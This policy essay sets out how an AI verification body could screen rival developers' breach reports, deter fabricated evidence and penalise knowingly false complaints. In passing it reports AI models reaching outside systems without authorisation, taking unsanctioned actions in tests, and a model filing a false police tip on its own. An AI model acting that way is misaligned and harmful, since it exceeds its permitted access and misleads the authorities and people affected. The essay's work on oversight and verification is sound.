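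Arms-control treaties specify who may start or stop an inspection in more detail than how much proof it requires. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state that it suspects of a violation. It must supply the information behind its suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 members of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't take part in that decision. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors enter the country, and it can shield unrelated secrets during the visit.

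Afterwards the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to ask and, if so, whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. An accuser who was honestly mistaken pays nothing. This distinction is sensible for AI too, since honest reporters would otherwise hesitate.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reverses the default by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request. The request can rely on the treaty's global sensor network or on a state's own technical means, such as satellites, as long as the state gathered the data in line with international law. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tested the rule.

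Under the chemical treaty's default, an inspection goes ahead if 11 council members decline to stop it, while under the test-ban treaty's, 22 members can prevent one by declining to approve it. On either council, a state may vote with its allies whatever the evidence shows. An AI regime could avoid some of this by giving the decision to a panel with no ties to any developer. It could then use both defaults, letting inquiries go ahead unless the panel stops them but requiring majority approval for inspections.

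No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Accusing another government strains diplomatic relations, which has apparently deterred states even though the formal threshold is low. AI developers with a product launch at stake may be much less reluctant to accuse a competitor.

The closest precedent for weighing a rival's evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. From 2005, the United States and other governments gave it documents describing Iranian work related to a nuclear warhead, but Iran called the documents forgeries.

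The IAEA compared the documents with one another and with other information, looking at technical details, dates, and the people and organisations involved. It also used its own research and what Iran had told it. In November 2011 it reported that more than ten states had supplied information, and that it judged this information credible overall. In its final assessment, in December 2015, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and carried out some activities after that, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills.

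A screener could copy the method but should count sources carefully. Allied intelligence services share material, so information from ten states may come from far fewer original sources. The agency's treatment of the accused is a poorer model. In 2008 it reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. Iran therefore had to respond to documents it could not take away and examine for signs of forgery. A triage body could accept secret evidence as a reason to ask B a question, but should never base a public finding on it.

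### What counts as independent support

Two pieces of evidence about B are independent if no single person could have faked both and no single innocent mistake would produce both. Four kinds of evidence could meet that test, depending on who supplies them.

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Which jobs ran on B's chips, and when | B used another cluster or mislabelled a job |
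| Evaluation logs | Whether the test ran, on which model and with what result | B wrote the log afterwards or searched badly for it |
| Interviews | Who planned, ran or cancelled the test | Staff are loyal, coached or badly informed |
| Inspection | Whether the records agree with the machines and the staff | Someone removed the evidence before the visit |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for checking compute records called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier checks it, for instance by re-running some of the declared jobs. If the register accounts for nearly all the available chip time, there isn't enough left for a hidden training run. Re-running jobs requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". But A's complaint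 is easier to check, because the inspectors only need to know when the March run started and whether the test came first.

A's own evidence is much weaker. Its analysts estimated B's power use partly from pictures of B's cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart expect that it will be hard to tell what chips are doing from measures such as power consumption, at least when a government is trying to hide something. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main methods, and explain that a power reading is less exact when it includes equipment other than the chips, such as cooling systems.

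Evaluation logs are better evidence, but even an honest search can miss them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, the company discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. If B says it can't find a record of the test, the body should ask how B searched before treating the gap as evidence of a breach.

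When a rival's allegation concerns a model's behaviour, an outside tester can produce evidence that depends on neither company. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, and that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, an inspector who repeated the test five times would miss the behaviour about 31% of the time, while 20 runs would reduce this to about 1%. Failing to reproduce a rival's claim is therefore weak evidence against it unless the tester ran enough trials.

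Interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, for visits of equal length so that whistleblowers don't stand out. The verifier could ask staff privately whether the company's declarations match what they know. At B, the inspectors could interview ten engineers for 40 minutes each, including the two who ran the January schedule. A small, loyal team might still lie consistently, so the inspectors should also check the answers against the records.

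Proposals for verifying AI agreements focus more on detecting governments that hide violations than on detecting accusers who invent them. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, with a strong precedent. In a footnote on whistleblower programmes, Baker and colleagues note that financial rewards could tempt employees to make fake allegations, and propose paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. This would deter an employee who wants a reward, but it may not deter a rival whose aim is to have its competitor investigated.

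Baker and colleagues' ladder for ambiguous findings resembles the one above, moving from requests for clarification through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a precautionary pause. They also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to stop a developer from combining many ambiguous violations into a significant one. That would be risky when rivals supply the evidence, because a competitor could make many ambiguous allegations. If a 25% probability of a violation were enough for a partial penalty, the penalized developer would be innocent three times out of four at that threshold.

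Rivals would have an even larger role under the agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists challenge inspections and whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden AI chips. The agreement would also support separate efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance, and those two countries would be the first members of its governing council. That council would need the chemical treaty's rule that keeps accuser and accused out of the decision.

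### When somebody fabricates the evidence

A fabricator can plant real evidence instead of forging a document. At Japan's canoe sprint championships in September 2017, Yasuhiro Suzuki put a supplement containing a banned steroid into a drink belonging to a younger rival, Seiji Komatsu. Komatsu then failed a genuine drug test. The Japan Times (2018) reports that Suzuki admitted doing this and received an eight-year ban. According to The Asahi Shimbun, Suzuki ranked fifth in the competition for places in a four-man Olympic kayak and confessed out of guilt. The authorities lifted Komatsu's provisional ban, but The Japan Times reports that his results from the championships did not count.

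The laboratory had made no mistake, so retesting the sample would only have confirmed the result. An accomplice inside B could do something similar by deleting a test result and reporting that the test never took place. Before the inspectors rely on a gap in B's records, they should find out who could edit those records and when anyone last did.

Forging documents used to take skill and time. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user, posing as a software engineer, claimed in a post that received 86,000 upvotes that a food delivery company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered the most desperate ones worse-paid orders. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* reports that when its journalist Casey Newton asked for proof, the source sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and then an 18-page technical paper marked confidential, with charts and formulas.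 The paper fooled Newton at first, and he writes that he would once have trusted such a document largely because it would have taken so long to make.

Several checks exposed the hoax. Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which found a hidden watermark used in images made with Google's AI. The source couldn't suggest a colleague who might help Newton understand the paper. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted the messaging account. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company pointed out that firms describe their experiments in narrow technical documents, whereas this one supported every claim in the post, even those unrelated to its subject. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* adds that the badge said "Uber Eats" where a real one would say "Uber". By then, executives from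 both Uber Eats and DoorDash had publicly denied the story.

The watermark check would not catch a forger who used software that adds no watermark, so a clean result is weak evidence that the log is authentic. Honest insiders also refuse to identify themselves, so a failed name check is weak evidence of forgery. The engineer's objection would be harder for a forger to overcome. A triage body could remove any clue to the source of B's alleged log, then ask two people who have run safety tests at other developers whether it looks like something a real team would produce.

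Ordinary fact-checking can be enough to expose a forgery. Early in 2003, the IAEA received documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. They came from a government that believed the allegation. The IAEA soon found that names and titles in the documents didn't match the officials in office at the time, and in March it told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

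A false report may now arrive even if nobody meant to deceive. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form while carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic concedes in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.

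In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", but the web page gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A screener who compared the form with the page would have noticed the discrepancy. A spam filter could just as easily discard a true report, so a person should read everything it filters out.

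The same thing could happen between AI developers, since an agent running on one company's model could report another company without being told to. The disclosure form should therefore have a field for whether an AI system wrote or sent the report, and a screener should try to reach a human who will vouch for it.

Documents that are easy to forge provide weaker corroboration, even when most of them are real. Suppose a genuine log like the one about B would reach the body in 10 of every 100 guilty cases and 1 of every 100 innocent ones. That ten-to-one ratio raised the chance of a breach to 77%. If forgers also send a convincing fake in 4 of every 100 cases, whether or not the developer is guilty, the body receives a log in about 14 of every 100 guilty cases and 5 of every 100 innocent ones. The ratio is then less than three to one, and a log raises the chance of a breach to only 48%.

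The best remedy is to get the record from the system that produced it. If B rents the data centre for its main cluster, the owner may have separate booking or power data. Developers could also give the triage body a daily hash of their scheduling records and test logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it changes if anyone alters a single character. If someone later produced a backdated log, its hash would not match the one submitted for that date. This protects B against an outside forger and stops B from inventing a January test in April, though it can't show that a log was truthful when B first wrote it.

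### Requiring two reports before acting

A simpler way to guard against a single false accusation is to wait for a second accusation before acting. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed allegation escrows, in which a reporter deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only when someone else deposits a matching one. Callisto uses this idea for reports of sexual assault. The escrow helps people who would speak up if they knew they weren't alone, and spares them the risk of being first.

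Such a rule can miss many breaches. In the earlier example, an insider reported 30% of real breaches and made an allegation in 2% of innocent cases. Suppose B has two well-placed insiders who decide independently. If the body acts on any report, it learns of 51% of breaches and disturbs about 4% of innocent developers. If it waits for both insiders to report, it disturbs 0.04% of innocent developers but learns of only 9% of breaches. An escrow may encourage more people to come forward, but even if it doubled each insider's reporting rate to 60%, both would report only 36% of breaches.

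The rule is also easy for a rival to satisfy. A could ask its analysts and a friendly campaign group to file separately, while an honest engineer who was the only outsider to see B's schedule would wait forever. Even when a second witness exists, an insider may wait for months, and by then B's training run will be over. Escrows suit grievances where the main obstacle is the fear of speaking alone. For safety breaches, a body could offer an escrow to insiders who would otherwise say nothing, but it should ask their permission to open a deposit early if the deposit describes an immediate danger. A report that includes a checkable document should never have to wait for a second report.

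Acting on every report can also expose the person who filed it. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model a wrongdoer who can't see a witness's report but can see whether investigators arrive. If they arrive only after a report, the wrongdoer knows that the witness talked. He can keep the witness silent by threatening in advance to retaliate if investigators arrive. Investigators learn more if they sometimes come without a report and sometimes stay away after receiving one.

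Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a related idea in a phone survey of garment workers in Bangladesh. The survey recorded a random share of answers as "yes" whatever the worker had said, so no recorded "yes" proved that a particular person had complained. Reports of physical and sexual harassment more than tripled compared with ordinary questioning. Engineers deciding whether to report a frontier developer may behave differently from workers answering a survey, but the fear of exposure is similar.

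How much an inspection reveals to an AI developer about who reported it depends on how often inspections happen anyway. Suppose developer B thinks there is a 10% chance that one particular engineer will report it in any quarter. If inspectors come only after a report, a visit proves that the engineer reported it. If they visit 10% of developers at random and follow up 40% of reports, a visit leaves B only 31% sure. But then 60% of reports, including true ones, bring no prompt inspection, which is a serious drawback when a breach could be dangerous.

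Inquiries can protect the source with less total harm, because each one does so little harm to an innocent developer. The body could send an inquiry to every developer named in a credible report and to a random 20% of developers each quarter. After receiving an inquiry, B would be only about 36% sure that the engineer had talked. Regular inquiries would also give a rival less control over timing, since B would have to keep its test records in order whether or not A was about to launch a product.

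## Penalising knowingly false reports

Suppose inspectors find Developer B's monitoring test. B ran it in January, as the agreement required, but under another name. Developer A's complaint was wrong, B's engineers have lost a week, and B wants somebody to be penalised. Whether anyone should be penalised depends on what A and the engineer knew when they filed.

### Four ways a report can fail

| Kind of report | Example | Protection under the EU Whistleblower Directive | Special penalty under existing rules |
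|---|---|---|---|
| True but unproven | B skipped the test, but no surviving record shows it | Yes | None |
| Honestly mistaken | The engineer saw a schedule without the test, and B added it later | Yes | None |
| Reckless | The engineer repeats a rumour as fact without asking where it came from | Probably not | Rarely |
| Knowingly false | The engineer watched the test run and reports that it never took place | No | Usually |

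A triage body often can't tell a true but unproven report from an honest mistake, because both end with a closed file and no breach on record. Closing a case should therefore never count as evidence against the person who reported it.

To penalise a lie, the body has to prove that the statement was untrue and that the reporter knew this when filing. Knowledge is much harder to prove. The best evidence would be a forged log, a message to a colleague, or two drafts of a power estimate with the awkward readings missing from the second. The reporter shouldn't have to prove anything. The body should also bring the case itself, since B could use proceedings of its own to find out who had reported it. Article 23(1) of the Directive, which WeMoral's *Whistleblower retaliation penalties under the EU Directive* reproduces, addresses this kind of abuse by requiring penalties for anyone who brings "vexatious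 proceedings" against a reporter.

Recklessness is the difficult case. A company that doesn't care whether its complaint is true can do as much harm as one that lies, and is probably more common. But carelessness is a matter of degree, and the threat of punishment for it would frighten a careful engineer who is only 70% sure. The fairest compromise is to penalise both individuals and companies for lying, but to make only companies pay the costs of reckless complaints, because they have lawyers and analysts who can check a claim before filing it.

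### What the existing rules punish

Article 23(2) of the Directive requires member states to have effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for people shown to have knowingly reported or published false information. They must also provide for compensation. A reckless reporter fails the reasonable-grounds test and so loses the Directive's protection, but Article 23(2) doesn't require any further penalty.

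Each country chooses the form of the penalty. WeMoral's *Penalties for false whistleblower report in EU*, a comparison by a company that sells reporting software, counts 12 countries with administrative fines, nine with criminal penalties and six where the only consequence is losing whistleblower protection. Spain's fines range from €30,001 to €300,000, while Latvia's are at most €700. Greece requires at least two years in prison. Ireland allows up to two years and a fine of up to €100,000, and JD Supra's *EU Whistleblowing Directive* adds that a person can sue someone who knowingly reported false information about them. In 2024 the European Commission listed penalties among the parts of the Directive that member states had not yet fully put into national law.

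These penalties are meant for employees. Spain's maximum would ruin most engineers, but it is less than 1% of the $50 million that a company might gain by delaying a competitor's model.

Anti-doping bodies can threaten the careers of people who knowingly make false reports. Under its *Whistleblower Policy* (2020), UK Anti-Doping immediately ends its agreement with a whistleblower who does this and may charge them with tampering. The normal penalty for tampering under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code is a four-year ban. The International Testing Agency also withdraws its protection and may treat the false report as a breach of anti-doping rules. Its reporters promise not to state anything they "should have reasonably known" to be untrue, which also covers carelessness, but the policy mentions a possible breach only for knowingly false reports.

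Spectators and journalists aren't bound by the Code, so neither agency can ban them from sport. Similarly, a private AI triage body could penalise the developers that signed its agreement, and their staff if their contracts allowed it, but not a campaign group that hadn't signed the agreement.

The SEC relies on the declaration that people sign under penalty of perjury when they seek an award, and on the threat of losing that award. Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, people who knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement lose the award unless the SEC decides that an exception would serve the public interest. The SEC can also permanently bar them from applying for awards.

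The SEC can impose the same bar on someone who makes three or more award applications that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It must warn the applicant about each of the first three and allow 30 days to withdraw it without consequences. The applicant can also reply in writing before the SEC decides on a bar. The bar applies only to award applications, so a barred person can still report a concern. An AI body should copy this feature, because a company that has lied before may later have a true and urgent report.

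The legal-fee rule in the False Claims Act comes closest of the American rules to punishing recklessness. If a private plaintiff pursues a fraud case that the government declined to join, and loses, the court can make the plaintiff pay the defendant's reasonable legal fees and expenses. The court must find that the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass, but it need not find that the plaintiff knew the claim was false. A federal appeals court wrote in 2002 that such awards are for rare and special circumstances.

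AI law so far contains little on penalising knowingly false reports. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, but it has no equivalent rule for statements about a competitor's models.

### How rarely anyone pays

The SEC publishes more than most agencies about people who misuse its programme. The law firm Orrick (2021) reports that in September 2021 the SEC barred two people who had filed hundreds of frivolous award applications and ignored repeated warnings. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency barred five more people that year and received about 27,000 tips. The report discusses those bars under frivolous claims and gives no figure for people punished for lying.

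A persistent reporter can create a lot of work. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. A ban on award applications doesn't stop people from sending tips. An AI triage body would need a way to group such reports and read them together, especially because a rival could use software to write thousands of them.

Knowingly false reports can lead to criminal convictions. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia sentenced Jeffrey Parker to six months in prison for making false statements. He had set up email accounts in the names of real patients to accuse an acquaintance of breaking medical privacy law, then claimed he was receiving threats as a whistleblower. In anti-doping, publicised charges against informants for false tips are hard to find. The Japanese canoeist who spiked a rival's drink received an eight-year ban for sabotage, and only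 after he confessed.

A policy paper from FREE Policy Briefs reports "very few anecdotal cases" of malicious or false reports under American reward programmes. This is somewhat reassuring, but penalties could also be rare because lies are hard to prove. An agency that drops a weak tip has little reason to spend months finding out whether the informant invented it, and a lie that succeeds is not counted. Designers of an AI verification regime should therefore assume that they will catch few liars.

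### Why the fine would have to be so large

Suppose a company gains $50 million by delaying a competitor with a false report, and the triage body can prove the lie 5% of the time. To deter the report, the expected fine has to exceed the gain, so the fine must be more than $50 million divided by 0.05, or $1 billion. This assumes the company keeps the $50 million even when caught.

If an honest reporter has a 1% risk of receiving a $1 billion fine by mistake, the expected cost of reporting is $10 million. Honest reporters often gain nothing by coming forward, so they have little reason to take that risk. An engineer couldn't pay such a fine anyway, and raising a fine beyond what a person owns adds fear but little deterrence.

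The same error rates could also mean that most of the reporters fined are honest. If 20 out of 240 reports are lies, the body will fine one liar (5% of 20) and about two honest reporters (1% of 220). Liars would be the majority of those fined only if more than one report in six was a lie.

Raising the fine can't solve this, because the honest reporter's expected cost rises in proportion. A smaller gain or better proof reduces both.

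| Rival's gain from a false report | Chance of proving the lie | Fine needed to deter | Expected cost to an honest reporter at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| $50 million | 25% | $200 million | $2 million |
| $1 million | 5% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| $1 million | 25% | $4 million | $40,000 |

If the inquiry is secret and B's training continues, A's false complaint does little more than take up a day or two of a B compliance officer's time. Sending random inquiries to all developers reduces A's gain further, since B would have to answer some of them anyway. Together these measures would certainly reduce the gain, but I can only guess whether they would bring it from $50 million down to $1 million.

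Reducing the gain also discourages reports that no panel could prove to be lies, such as a reckless complaint or an accurate one that A has held back until the week before B's launch. An honest rival keeps what it is entitled to, because if B did skip the test, the inspectors will find out and B will lose the resulting head start.

This approach has two weak points. A can recover much of the gain by leaking its own complaint, so the agreement needs a separate penalty for leaks that applies whatever A believed about the test. And the body will sometimes have to order a pause because a report describes an immediate danger. American courts normally require a party that wins a preliminary injunction to put up security for the other side's losses in case the order proves wrongful. Similarly, a company that asks for an emergency pause could deposit money to cover B's losses, and get it back unless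 the complaint was reckless or knowingly false. Individuals shouldn't have to deposit anything, and the body should never delay an urgent pause to wait for a deposit.

### A model of rewards and fines

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017; final journal version 2021) studies how large a fine whistleblowers should face when they can also earn rewards. In the model, an employee sees whether the company has broken the law and decides whether to report the company. A court then reaches a verdict, which may be wrong. The employee collects a reward if the court convicts the company and pays a fine if it acquits.

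Suppose the reward is $10 million and the court convicts 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones. A liar has a 10% chance of the reward, worth $1 million on average, and a 90% chance of the fine, so lying loses money on average if the fine is above about $1.1 million. An honest reporter has an 80% chance of the reward, worth $8 million on average, and a 20% chance of the fine, so reporting is worthwhile if the fine is below $40 million. A fine equal to the reward falls between the two limits if the court's error rates are both below half.

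If retaliation for reporting does damage worth *P* to the employee's career, a reward equal to the fine plus 2*P* has the same effect. With a fine of $5 million and career damage of $1 million, that reward is $7 million.

This range of workable fines is wide, but it doesn't carry over to a rival's complaint, for three reasons. First, the liar in the model profits only if the court wrongly convicts, whereas a rival can profit from the delay even if B is cleared. Second, the basic model fines everyone whose case fails, even honest reporters. Buccirossi and colleagues correct this by adding a second trial, in which the reporter answers for lying, but they assume that this trial convicts more than half of the liars, so their model doesn't cover a body that can prove only 5% of lies. Third, the model's employee reports for money, so without a reward any risk of a fine would keep them silent. Real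 engineers also report out of conscience, but a regime that offers them no reward can't frighten them much without losing reports.

Improving the accuracy of the courts is the only change in the model that always helps, because it both encourages honest reports and discourages false ones. For an AI verification body, that favours spending money on reliable records over raising fines.

The model also covers an employee who offers to keep quiet in return for a bribe. Under some combinations of rewards and fines, the employee can profit by blackmailing an innocent company with a false report. A rival could do the same by offering to withdraw its complaint in exchange for a licence or a supply of chips. The agreement should forbid such deals, and a complaint should stay open even if the company that filed it wants to withdraw it.

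### An experiment on false reports

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018; final version 2020) tested in *Whistleblower Protection* what happens when a false report benefits the person who makes it. They recruited 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, who earned €21 each on average. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four. In each round, an employer could break a rule and gain money at the expense of a third party. An employee saw this and could report it to a prosecutor, who decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

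The computer made some employees more productive than others, and employers earned more by replacing the less productive ones. Those employees therefore had a reason to file a false report if reporting would save their jobs. The researchers varied when it did:

| When a report protected the employee from dismissal | False reports by less / more productive employees | True reports by less / more productive employees | Reports that the prosecutor investigated |
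|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 23% / 14% | 76% / 64% | 93% |
| Always | 81% / 38% | 97% / 89% | 65% |
| Only if an investigation confirmed it | 19% / 5% | 92% / 80% | 79% |

The percentages for false reports measure how often employees chose to report an employer who had followed the rule. Automatic protection led to more true reports but also far more false ones, and prosecutors became less willing to investigate. As a result, employers broke the rule at least as often as they did without protection. When only confirmed reports earned protection, false reports fell to the level seen without protection or below, and true reports stayed high. With this condition, employers with a less productive employee broke the rule 20% of the time, compared with 39% under automatic protection.

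Some people lied even though they had little to gain. Of the 44 participants who played the more productive employee under an employer who had done nothing wrong, ten always filed a false report, although employers almost never dismissed such employees. On average, those ten were more risk-averse than the 16 who never filed one. In another version of the game, every investigation cost the employer money, but this did not significantly change the number of false reports. A triage body shouldn't expect concern for the accused developer to deter a rival from making false reports.

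A later laboratory experiment let managers embezzle money and gave some employees immunity, anonymity or both. Protection again increased honest reports and reduced embezzlement, but also increased false reports.

The Hamburg experiment tested removing the gain from lying, but nobody in it could fine a liar, so it doesn't show what a penalty would add. The stakes were also tiny compared with those of a delayed model launch. Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend protecting only people whose reports prove true, because real investigations take years and honest people need protection in the meantime. Their example is Brigitte Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who correctly reported her employer and lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled for her.

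An AI regime can avoid that dilemma because an engineer and a rival company want different things from a report. The engineer wants protection from dismissal and lawsuits, which has to start on the day of the report. The rival wants its competitor to slow down, and that can wait until somebody has confirmed the breach.

### When a company is behind the report

If a company orders an employee to lie and only the employee is punished, the company can treat the penalty as a business expense. The agreement therefore has to cover companies that direct or pay for reports. Losing confidentiality, on terms they accepted in advance, is a serious enough penalty for individuals, and developers can pay fines.

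| What happened | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| A manager orders an employee to report something that both know is false | Fine and costs | Loses confidentiality, unless the employee exposes the order first |
| The company gives an honest employee a forged document to report | Fine and costs | No penalty |
| The company pays an insider, who invents evidence to earn the money | Costs if it ignored warning signs, and a fine if it knew | Loses confidentiality |
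| The company pays for a true report and hides the payment | Fine for a false disclosure form | No penalty, unless the individual also lied about it |
| An employee lies without the company's knowledge | No penalty, if it corrects the report as soon as it learns the truth | Loses confidentiality |

Anti-doping rules offer a partial precedent. The World Anti-Doping Agency's standard for 2027 includes "procuring false testimony from witnesses" in its definition of tampering and defines a person to include an organisation. Under that wording, a club that paid a witness to lie about a rival could itself be guilty of tampering, although the duty to pursue liars covers only athletes and their support staff.

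The exemption for an employee who exposes the order spares someone who was under pressure, and it also makes lies easier to prove. Fabricating a technical complaint usually takes several people, and each of them could report the others. If one in four fabricated complaints came to light in this way, the chance of proving a lie would rise from 5% to 25%, and the necessary fine would fall by four-fifths. Antitrust authorities use the same method to break up cartels. The body should still ask for documents, because a disgruntled employee could falsely accuse A of ordering a lie.

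A company might also escape a penalty because the officer who signs its complaint doesn't know what its other employees know. An analyst at A, for example, may know that the power readings have an innocent explanation, while the officer does not. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. Judges elsewhere have been reluctant to infer an intention to deceive by combining facts that each employee knew innocently. The triage body can avoid this dispute by making the officer certify that everyone who produced the evidence has read the complaint and agrees with it. An officer who certifies this without asking them is lying, which is easy to prove.

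American antitrust law adds another risk for a rival. It generally protects companies that petition the government, even if they do so to hurt a competitor. It does not protect sham petitions, which the Supreme Court defined in 1993 as those that no reasonable party could expect to succeed and that use the process itself to hurt a competitor. The protection may not extend to complaints to a private triage body. In 1988 the Court refused it to steel-conduit makers who had packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep out plastic conduit. A developer that tried to use the triage body against a competitor could therefore face an antitrust suit for triple damages. The threat of such a suit could also deter honest companies from reporting, so the developers should agree not to sue each other over complaints made in confidence and on reasonable grounds.

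Besides fining company A, the body could make it pay for the inspection, much as the chemical weapons treaty allows after an abusive request. The body should still read A's complaints, but it could require an outside auditor to check them for the next two years.

### When an AI agent writes the report

If an executive at A tells an AI agent to invent evidence against B, the executive has lied, just as if they had invented it themselves. It is less clear who knew what if the executive asks for a complaint about B's power use, the agent adds a false detail, and the executive signs the complaint without reading it closely. In that case, nobody at A knew the detail was false.

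Under the False Claims Act, a contractor who bills the government falsely acts "knowingly" if it knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. A triage body could apply the first two tests to everyone. An executive who tells an AI agent to make a report as damaging as possible and not to show its sources has deliberately avoided finding out whether the report is true. Recklessness would be enough to make a company pay costs, as it is for complaints that people write.

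The form can make this easier to prove by asking the signer to confirm that a person has checked every factual claim against its source. An executive who signs without that check may not know that the complaint is false, but does know that the confirmation is false. The body should also require the company to keep the agent's instructions and logs until the case closes. If the log shows that the agent marked a figure as unsupported, the body has good reason to ask who read the log, although the entry doesn't prove that any human knew.

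An AI agent may also file a false report that nobody asked for, as Anthropic's model did with the Philadelphia police. No person has lied at that point, so a fine for lying would make no sense. The company should pay for the time the report wasted, and should have to withdraw it and explain what happened by a deadline, perhaps two working days after discovering it. If its managers find out and say nothing while inspectors visit B, they have knowingly let a false report stand, and the body should treat the company as if it had filed the report on purpose.

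### Would it be better to have no special penalty?

Many advocates for whistleblowers distrust penalties for knowingly false reports. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found in *EU member states need to enhance their whistleblower protection laws* that all but one of the national laws it reviewed punish such reports. In three countries, the penalties are significantly higher than some of those for breaking whistleblower protection. Transparency International objects that this makes false reports look like a bigger problem than retaliation. An engineer who reads about a fine of €300,000 may not trust a court to tell a mistake from a lie, even if the law protects mistakes. An accused developer can also use the threat of a penalty to frighten the next reporter. Since proven lies are rare and laws against fraud, perjury and defamation already exist, a special penalty may frighten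 many people even though it would punish very few.

This argument is largely right for individuals. Most have little to gain from a false report, and those who could benefit have more to fear from losing their anonymity and reputation than from a fine they can't pay. A triage body that fined engineers would get fewer reports from the people who know most.

The case against penalties is much weaker when the reports come from companies. The evidence that false reports are rare comes mainly from employees and from American programmes, which already threaten liars with prosecution. It is a poor guide to how a developer would behave if it stood to gain $50 million and faced no such threat. Ordinary law is also a poor substitute for a penalty when reports are secret. An accused developer can't sue over a complaint it has never seen, and a defamation case would expose the sources that the triage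 body has promised to protect. Perjury laws generally cover sworn statements in official proceedings, not a form sent to a private organisation. Unless the developers write a penalty into their agreement, a company could lie to the triage body with very little risk.

Someone still has to pay for the week B lost. A disclosed its December readings and the engineer claimed to know only what the schedule had shown, so neither lied and neither should pay. B did nothing wrong either, so the triage body could refund an innocent developer's reasonable inspection costs from the levy that all developers pay. B would then have less reason to look for someone to blame, and its lawyers less reason to argue that every mistaken report was a lie.
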